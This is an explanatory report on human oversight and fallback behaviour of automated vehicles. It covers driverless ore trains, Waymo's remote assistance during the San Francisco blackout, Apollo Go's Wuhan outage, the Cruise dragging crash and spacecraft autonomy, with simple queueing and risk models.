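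A truck can pull onto a level crossing when the train is already much too close to stop. The train driver could sound the horn and brake, but could not prevent the collision. Safety at crossings depends mainly on lights and barriers that keep road users off the track, and on detecting a stranded vehicle early enough to warn the train. Removing the driver therefore probably reduces safety at crossings less than one might expect.

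When an automatic train loses contact with its signalling system, it usually brakes to a halt. Stopping is close to a safe state for an ore train in the desert, since there are no passengers to get hot or walk along the track. The stopped train still blocks the line, and someone may have to travel a long way to restart it.

A derailed train needs even more help. In June 2023, as many as 30 wagons of an autonomous train left the track near the port of Dampier, according to *Fully loaded Rio Tinto’s autonomous train crashes in Australia*. Engineering News' *Empty Rio Tinto iron ore train derails in Western Australia* reports another derailment, of about 38 empty wagons, in February 2024. Other trains could keep running because that stretch had two tracks, but crews had to recover the wagons.

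On 13 May 2024, an autonomous train ran into a broken-down train about 80 km from the town of Karratha. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*.

Recovering a failed train is awkward for an automatic railway because train protection normally keeps trains apart, but a recovery locomotive has to drive up to the failed train. The Mining and Energy Union claimed that controllers had sent an "on-site" override to the wrong train, a loaded one to the south. Rio Tinto had introduced the override after an earlier collision at Marandoo, to prevent collisions during recovery, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry*. If the union is right, the accident began with a human command, and the automation did not catch the mistake. The union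 blamed management rather than the controllers.

Rio Tinto said that nobody was near the collision. The union said that workers repairing the failed train had to flee after a mayday call, as Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports. Both could be true if the workers got clear in time. After its own reviews, the company said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and procedures were safe. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) did not investigate, but the national rail safety regulator did, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The union's explanation remains a claim until an independent account establishes what the controllers sent and to which train. It does fit the pattern in factory robot cells, where much of the danger comes when people have to deal with a stopped machine.

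These accidents do not show that AutoHaul is more dangerous than trains with drivers. Rio Tinto's competitors BHP and Fortescue have also had derailments in the Pilbara, and a fair comparison would count accidents per kilometre travelled. One of the region's worst accidents involved a BHP train that had a driver. In November 2018, the 2.86-kilometre, 42,500-tonne train ran away, and BHP derailed it on purpose to stop it. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track. The ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) attributes the accident partly to poor risk assessment and unclear instructions to drivers about a critical safety step.

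## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Unlike a driverless train, which has its track mostly to itself, a robotaxi shares the street with other traffic and often meets situations its designers did not plan for. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has people in remote offices who advise its cars when this happens. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent more requests than these people could answer promptly, and some cars stopped in the road while they waited.

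### How a car gets advice

Waymo's remote staff answer specific requests from the driving software rather than watching the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software can use or reject their advice. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free agent trained in that kind of problem. The agent may only have to check whether the car is empty, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent then takes the next request, usually from a different car.

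Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, McNamara wrote, and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. The software can also delay following an agent's suggestion, as it does in one of Waymo's videos when a cyclist is about to ride through the proposed route.

Nobody at Waymo drives the cars by remote control. The closest equivalent is a tool for moving a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Only the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the US who also deal with collisions, police and towing, may use this tool. As of February 2026, the team had not used it outside training.

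Agents can also get a stopped car to move by advising it. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. Police and firefighters can switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. During a shooting in Austin, an officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to do this, then drove the car into a garage, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports. An ambulance had to look for another route.

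In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the overseas ones, not including the time an agent needs to read a message and respond. By September 2026 the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet*, which gives the earlier figure of 70 agents. If that figure still held, each agent would have had about 54 cars.

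This arrangement depends on the software detecting when it is uncertain, because a car that misjudges a situation with high confidence sends no request. It also depends on agents having time to answer, which was a problem during the San Francisco blackout.

### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then take turns crossing. But the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that the car should cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes this as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

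Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two regulators of robotaxis. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

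Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This figure doesn't give a failure rate, because the successes may include cars that blocked an intersection for five minutes before driving on.

The filing also counts stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these between noon and 11 p.m. in the affected area, where 829 of its cars operated at some point. The company says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

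That percentage means there were at most 63 retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections waiting for commands, which are probably the same cases. If so, CBS News overstates how many cars blocked an intersection, because Waymo's retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic.

A few stalled cars can still do a lot of harm if they stop in the wrong place. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the substation (SFist, 2026, *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing*).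 Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves. This count would not include crews that waited or took another street.

The city also had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo who could move the cars that were in the way. Its dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in at least one case waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. CBS News reports that officials finally got through after the mayor called personally.

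### What went wrong

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the breakdown an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, which, by Waymo's timeline, could have been almost an hour before it did.

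Koopman's diagnosis fits the known facts, though the software's design also contributed. The cars could usually cross a dark intersection by themselves, but some waited for permission. In normal traffic, the software resolves most of its requests while an agent is still reading them, but at the dark signals, according to Waymo's filing, the cars waited until an agent dealt with the request.

Waymo has mostly fixed this by reducing the need for agents. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can then mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross intersections without sending a request. This removes a human check to keep traffic moving, so safety at those intersections depends more on the software.

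Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants more human capacity instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's motor vehicle department was already drafting standards for remote drivers.

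Waymo's fix deals only with dark traffic lights. Many cars could need help at once for other reasons, as in an earthquake or in the robotaxi outage in Wuhan in March 2026. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. In July 2026, California congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set standard procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, links the bill to more recent Waymo incidents that delayed emergency responders and worsened large traffic jams.

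CBS News instead attributes the stoppages to the loss of the mobile phone network, which it says cut the cars off from Waymo. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required one. Patchy reception may have made matters worse, but in its filing, Waymo blames the high volume of requests. If the whole area had lost contact, the agents would have received fewer requests.

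In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that behaves this way should count as Level 4. Level 4 requires a car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", and SAE International accepts even a stop in the lane as one. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in moving traffic where a human driver wouldn't is arguably only Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

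Smith also suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays keep growing. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who responds to a blocked car achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so taking requests strictly in order can waste the agents' time.

### How a queue builds up

A simple calculation shows how agents with plenty of spare time can fall behind when cars start to ask more often. Only the number of agents, c = 70, comes from Waymo, and it dates from two months after the blackout. The other inputs are assumptions:

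- N = 800 cars on the road (assumed).
- T = 3 minutes of driving between one request and the next (assumed).
- S = 0.5 minutes for an agent to answer a request (assumed).

The model also assumes that a car stands still from the moment it sends a request until it has the answer.

When all the agents are busy, they can answer c/S = 70/0.5 = 140 requests a minute. If no car had to wait for an agent, each would send a request every T + S = 3.5 minutes, and the 800 cars together would send about 229 a minute. That is more than the agents can answer, so a queue forms.

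The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. It levels off once the waiting has slowed the fleet down to the agents' pace. If W is the wait for an agent, each car sends one request every T + W + S minutes. Setting the fleet's requests equal to the agents' capacity gives

N/(T + W + S) = c/S

W = N/(c/S) − T − S = 800/140 − 3 − 0.5 ≈ 2.2 minutes

Each car then drives for 3 minutes and stops for 2.7 minutes, so it is stopped 47.5% of the time. At any moment, about 420 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer from an agent and 310 are waiting for an agent.

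The result depends heavily on how often the cars ask. In the table below, only the driving time between requests changes.

| Driving time between requests (assumed) | Requests per minute if no car waited | Wait for an agent | Time spent standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | Almost none | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 76 | Almost none | 4.8% |
| 3 minutes | 229 | 2.2 minutes | 47.5% |
| 1 minute | 533 | 4.2 minutes | 82.5% |

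If each car sends one request an hour, fewer than seven of the 70 agents are busy on average. The agents reach their limit when the driving time between requests falls to about 5.2 minutes. Requests can therefore become about ten times as frequent with little sign of trouble, but a further increase leaves much of the fleet stopped. That would fit Waymo's account of several calm hours followed by a backlog at about five o'clock.

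However, the assumed inputs are probably more severe than the actual conditions that evening. At 140 answers a minute, the agents would have handled 7,700 requests in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, and most of those would have involved a stop of more than two minutes. Waymo logged only 1,593 stops that long in 11 hours. The 829 cars in its filing also may not all have been on the road at once.

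The model's figure of 70 agents is too high for San Francisco, because those agents serve all of Waymo's cities and each can take only the kinds of request they have trained for. If 35 agents had been free for San Francisco, the wait in the model would be 7.9 minutes, more than three times as long as with 70.

With requests every three minutes, about 115 agents would be enough to prevent the queue, but most of them would be idle on a normal day. The original 70 would also be enough if the cars asked only every ten minutes. Waymo's software change makes the cars ask less often, but only about dark signals.

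### How many robots one person can handle

Robotics researchers use the fan-out rule to estimate how many robots one person can look after:

robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person has to spend on it before it can carry on. While the person deals with one robot, the others use up their neglect time. The added 1 counts the robot getting attention.

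If each answer takes half a minute, as assumed, one person could handle 121 cars that each drive for an hour between requests, but only seven that each drive for three minutes. Seventy people could therefore handle 8,470 cars on a quiet day but only 490 in the assumed blackout. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent, agents could keep up as long as each car drove for at least 21 minutes between requests.

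A company is likely to plan with an average neglect time, which works well only if the cars need help at unrelated times. If 800 cars each ask about once an hour for unrelated reasons, the agents get about 13 requests a minute, and a minute with twice as many would be rare. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at once, which resembles a common-cause failure except that the agents run out of attention.

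A surge in requests can barely change the average. Suppose a car requests help once an hour throughout a 30-day month, except for a single hour in which it makes 20 requests. It still averages about one request every 58 minutes. A company that set its staffing by that average would see no reason to hire more agents, although its agents would be overwhelmed in the hour when the city most needed the streets clear.

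### What the companies would not disclose

Checking whether a company has enough remote staff requires knowing how often its cars request help. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how often this happens: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that software improvements had reduced requests per mile, but gave no number. It had earlier refused to tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled in the blackout, calling the number a trade secret, but released its count of stoppages three weeks later.

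Markey's staff argue that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. For safety, the number of requests matters mainly in combination with the number of agents and what the cars do while they wait. A car that makes frequent requests but waits safely at the kerb may be less dangerous than one that makes few but waits in an intersection.

The investigation also found that practices varied between companies. Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, whereas most of the others said theirs give only guidance. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds.

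Markey's staff treat these delays as a serious risk and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research applies poorly to companies whose remote staff only advise, since the car still brakes for itself. In the blackout, cars stood for minutes because no agent was free, so a faster connection would have made almost no difference.

The companies said their vehicles would be safe even if remote staff gave no answer or a bad one. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a driverless Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. Markey's staff note that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without advice. Waymo says its cars can find one if they lose the connection, but in the blackout some stayed at the intersection while waiting for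 an answer.

### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026 tested the claim that a car will reject bad advice. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

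The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Markey's staff ask whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither problem seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence. The bus was stopped with its arms out, so a delay of a fraction of a second should hardly have mattered. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

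The case shows a limit to what the software can reject. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. In Austin, the software requested help because it could not confidently identify what the sensors had detected, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer. The companies' assurance may well hold for advice that would cause a collision, but it is much weaker for questions of fact that the car cannot resolve itself.

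The incident also supports the view that human intervention can make a system less safe. The car had stopped correctly, then broke the law after a person gave it a wrong answer. A stricter rule could have kept it there until its own cameras showed the arms folding or the bus leaving, whatever the agent said. Under that rule, cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind buses with broken lights and block more traffic.

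Remote agents may not be the main reason Waymos pass school buses, though. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the violations under review came after Waymo said every affected car had it. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry and is working on legislation to regulate it.

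## The Wuhan robotaxi outage of March 2026 and the limits of stopping

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stood still because too few people were free to answer their requests for help. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan, a large city in central China, stopped in the road for no reason their passengers could see. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

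### The evening of 31 March

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving emergency calls about stalled Apollo Go cars at around 8:57 p.m., as Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Police and transport officials went out to deal with the cars alongside Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, the police said in a statement that every passenger had got out safely, that no one was injured, and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure.

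The police statement did not give the number of stalled cars. A traffic officer said in a video that there were at least 100, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A later article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is even less certain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. The stalled cars therefore made up perhaps a tenth or a quarter of the fleet, depending on which fleet figure is right.

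Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could open the doors but had nowhere safe to go. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a man named Lu, whose car halted on the elevated Third Ring Road. He stayed inside because of the heavy traffic next to him. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stalled cars.

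The accounts of Lu's evening don't quite match. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a passenger with the same surname said his car drove itself to the side of the road at about 10 p.m., after nearly two hours, and that police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11. This would mean the car stopped soon after 8 p.m., almost an hour before the first calls to the police. Wang says the whole journey took nearly two hours, which would put the stop at about 9 p.m. and fits the police timeline better.

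Accounts of the emergency button also conflict. Lu, in an account HK01 relayed from another news outlet, said that the SOS button was useless when the car stopped and that calls through the rear screen kept disconnecting. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who called the company's hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who reached an agent within about 20 seconds of pressing the button. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

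These accounts can all be true. If many passengers pressed the button at about the same time, a few would have got through at once and the rest would have found the lines busy. Lu told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so the button seems to have worked for him eventually.

### What is known about the cause

Baidu has not explained the outage. On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation, but FintecDaily reported in early September that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Apollo Go's agents and recorded messages told passengers that there was a network problem, which is the closest the service has come to an explanation.

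Several outlets go further. 凤凰网's July article states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the central computers that serve the whole fleet, and that this triggered a programmed stop, but it doesn't explain the basis for this claim. The day after the outage, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, gave Wang the opinion that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software.

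The passengers' accounts give Zhu's view some support. Lu's car could drive itself to the roadside, so its driving software was working by then. The passenger who got through in seconds had a working voice connection, which counts against a complete loss of the mobile network but not against a fault in Baidu's servers.

Other details are harder to explain by a failure of the central system. A passenger named Zhou, whose account also appears in HK01, said that her car displayed a fault warning and drove on for more than ten minutes before it stopped. If all the cars had been programmed to halt as soon as they lost contact, hers should have stopped sooner, unless the connection was failing gradually. A total failure of the central system should also have stopped every car on the road, but it is unclear whether it did because nobody has published how many were out that night. A defective map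 or software update sent to many cars could produce a similar pattern. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had suspended service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault. The stopping of so many cars at about the same time is strong evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't show what that cause was.

### The permit freeze and the return of service

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the outage. At the end of April, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had also stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. The ministries did not comment. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, three government agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review the safety of their services.

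The freeze prevented companies from adding cars, starting new trials or expanding to new cities. It did not take existing fleets off the road, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally. If their cars had the same weakness as Baidu's, passengers were still exposed to it during the review.

The review ended in late June, and some cities resumed issuing permits in July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. 凤凰网 reported that by 3 August passengers could order a car in three districts away from the centre, though FintecDaily found that orders in one of them went unanswered for long periods.

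On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the terms that passengers accept when they order a ride. FintecDaily reports that the terms now describe the technology as still in testing and list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks. Listing network faults is not an admission that one caused the March outage. Without a published cause, other operators can't check whether their own cars could fail the same way, and nobody outside Baidu and the government can judge whether the repair was adequate.

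### How a central fault could stop a fleet

If a central fault caused the outage, a server probably failed and stopped sending the regular signal that resets a watchdog timer in each car. The timers would then have run out, and every car would have performed the same fallback, such as stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on.

Stopping a car that loses contact is a defensible design when only one car is affected. The car has lost much of its human control layer, and stopping it limits what can go wrong until someone restores the connection. On a city street, drivers steer around it and a recovery crew soon arrives.

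Stopping works much less well when a hundred cars do it at once. Suppose a company has 20 recovery crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach and move a car. A single stalled car waits about 20 minutes. If 100 cars stall at once, each crew has five to move, and the last passengers wait 100 minutes. These figures are assumptions, and the real delay would probably be longer because the crews would have to drive through traffic jams caused by the stalled cars.

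Remote staff may also be unable to help. In the San Francisco blackout, they had working connections but too many requests, so more staff would have shortened the wait. If the failed server also carries the cars' camera images and requests for help, more staff would make no difference. The control layer then becomes a source of common-cause failure, because one fault stops the cars and cuts off the people who would normally get them moving again.

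Driverless metro trains can stop safely when they lose their signals, because train protection systems keep the next train well back. Ring roads have no equivalent, so a lorry driver coming up behind a stalled robotaxi has to notice it and brake or change lanes in time, and the videos from Wuhan suggest that some drivers didn't.

The cars would not be better off without a control layer, because the connection was their only way to call for help, and Lu's car apparently needed outside help to leave its lane. If the reports are right, the weakness is that ordinary driving depended so heavily on the connection that the cars could not get out of traffic without it. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves, according to 凤凰网's July article.

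### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Moving out of traffic has its own dangers, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. It involved an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the robotaxi in the next lane.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review, with some technical details redacted, together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), a safety expert who later criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

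| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
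| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel fault and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Two errors led the car to move. The software calculated where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane.

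The car was already in the outermost lane, so this instruction should have kept it there. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to get cars away from moving traffic after a problem, which is what stranded passengers in Wuhan needed.

The software's failure to identify the woman as a pedestrian didn't affect this decision, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The car moved because the software had the wrong position for her. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

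The car eventually stopped because her body was resisting its motion, which made one of the rear wheels turn out of step with the others. The software treated this as a fault that required a stop, although nobody had designed the wheel check to detect a person under the car. Without that check, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Apart from the error in the map, Exponent found no sign of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The design itself was inadequate for the situation. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

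### What Cruise's remote staff knew

Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona could not have prevented the dragging from starting. The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again without their approval. By the time they connected, it was already pulling over.

The operators seem to have realised quickly that something terrible had happened. In an internal interview the following week, one described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another said they saw the car pulling to the side. The law firm could not confirm these accounts, because one operator declined to speak to its investigators and the other didn't reply.

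Whatever the operators knew did not reach the people who needed it. Cruise's incident team initially classed the crash as minor, based on what remote assistance had told it. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise staff member messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise then failed to explain this to California's motor vehicle department, which suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

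The connection was still useful once firefighters and police arrived. They told the remote staff through the car's link to keep the car still while rescuers freed the woman. Unlike the software, the staff could take account of people on the scene who knew where she was.

Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who could be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, and Fortune (2023) reported that the cars would now stay put in similar cases.

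Waiting would have caused little delay that night, since staff connected within five seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move quickly because of public anger about its cars blocking streets earlier. The Wuhan outage could lead companies to make the same choice. FintecDaily reported that the transport company Hello suspended its robotaxis in Zhuzhou, another Chinese city, in December 2025 after one caught a pedestrian underneath. A month earlier, another had failed to stop immediately after a collision.

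### When to stop and when to move

Neither "stop where you are" nor "pull over" is safe everywhere. A fallback has to compare the danger of staying with the danger of moving, and both depend on the circumstances. If r is the chance per minute that another vehicle will crash into the stopped car and cause serious injury, and t is the number of minutes until help arrives, then

risk of staying = 1 − (1 − r)^t

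The table below assumes that r is 1 in 1,000 on a fast elevated road and 1 in 100,000 on a quiet street. It also assumes that pulling over has a 0.5% chance of seriously injuring someone, rising to 20% just after a collision, when a person could be under the car.

| Situation | Wait for help | Risk of staying | Risk of moving | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated road | 3 minutes | 0.3% | 0.5% | Stay |
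| Elevated road | 100 minutes | 9.5% | 0.5% | Move |
| Quiet street | 100 minutes | 0.1% | 0.5% | Stay |
| Elevated road, just after a collision | 100 minutes | 9.5% | 20% | Stay |

The numbers are invented and count every serious injury as equally bad, but they show why one rule can't cover all four cases. Location and traffic mostly determine r, and also whether passengers can leave. The passenger who walked away in Wuhan did so easily, but Lu would have had to step out among lorries.

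The wait for help is harder for a car to estimate, because it depends on how many other cars are in trouble. If a car can't reach its control centre, it is more likely that other cars can't either and that help will be slow. A car that loses contact on a fast road therefore has more reason to leave its lane than one whose remote staff have just promised to send a crew. If there is no hard shoulder, it may be safer to drive slowly to the next exit, provided the sensors and brakes still work.

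The possibility that someone is hurt matters most in deciding whether a stopped car should move. The Cruise car's software shows how unreliable a machine's estimate can be after a collision, when its sensors may be blocked and the person may no longer be where the software last detected them. A car that has hit something should stay still unless it can account for what it hit, even if it has lost its connection and is blocking a lane. If the car is stopped somewhere dangerous, hazard lights and a call to the police over a separate connection can reduce the risk to other drivers, and someone on the scene can look underneath before it moves.

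## Spacecraft that must look after themselves between commands

A spacecraft at Mars or beyond has to wait minutes or hours for a reply from Earth, however many people are on duty, whereas a robotaxi's request for help normally reaches a remote agent in a fraction of a second. Nobody can supervise the spacecraft in real time, so it has to handle urgent faults itself. Its designers use this autonomy mainly to keep it intact and in contact until people can take over.

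### How long a signal takes

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, just under 300,000 km per second, so

one-way delay = distance / speed of light

Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. A signal therefore takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. Voyager 2, a probe that left Earth in 1977 and is now in interstellar space, was 21 billion km away in 2025, according to NASA.

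| Destination | Distance | One-way delay | Time for a question and an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, on average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mars, at its farthest | about 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Voyager 2, in 2025 | 21 billion km | 19.5 hours | 39 hours |

The delay rules out driving a Mars rover by joystick. On 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. If a driver on Earth had noticed a boulder in one of its pictures and sent a stop command at once, the rover would have gone about 40 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command, assuming Mars was at its average distance. On the Moon the delay would hardly matter, so it would not be a reason to make the self-building lunar factories that some engineers have proposed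 autonomous.

Some faults develop too fast for people on Earth to help. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives an example from Cassini, a Saturn orbiter whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after raising the pressure in the fuel tanks, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first reading arrived.

Besides being far away, spacecraft have to share the Deep Space Network, NASA's large radio antennas in California, Spain and Australia. Morgan considers it impractical to pay for continuous contact and round-the-clock staff. Only one dish, in Canberra, is powerful enough to send commands to Voyager 2 and its twin, Voyager 1. NASA scheduled that dish to be offline from May 2025 to February 2026, except for brief returns to service in August and December, which left months when nobody could have sent either probe a command.

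### From a fault to safe mode

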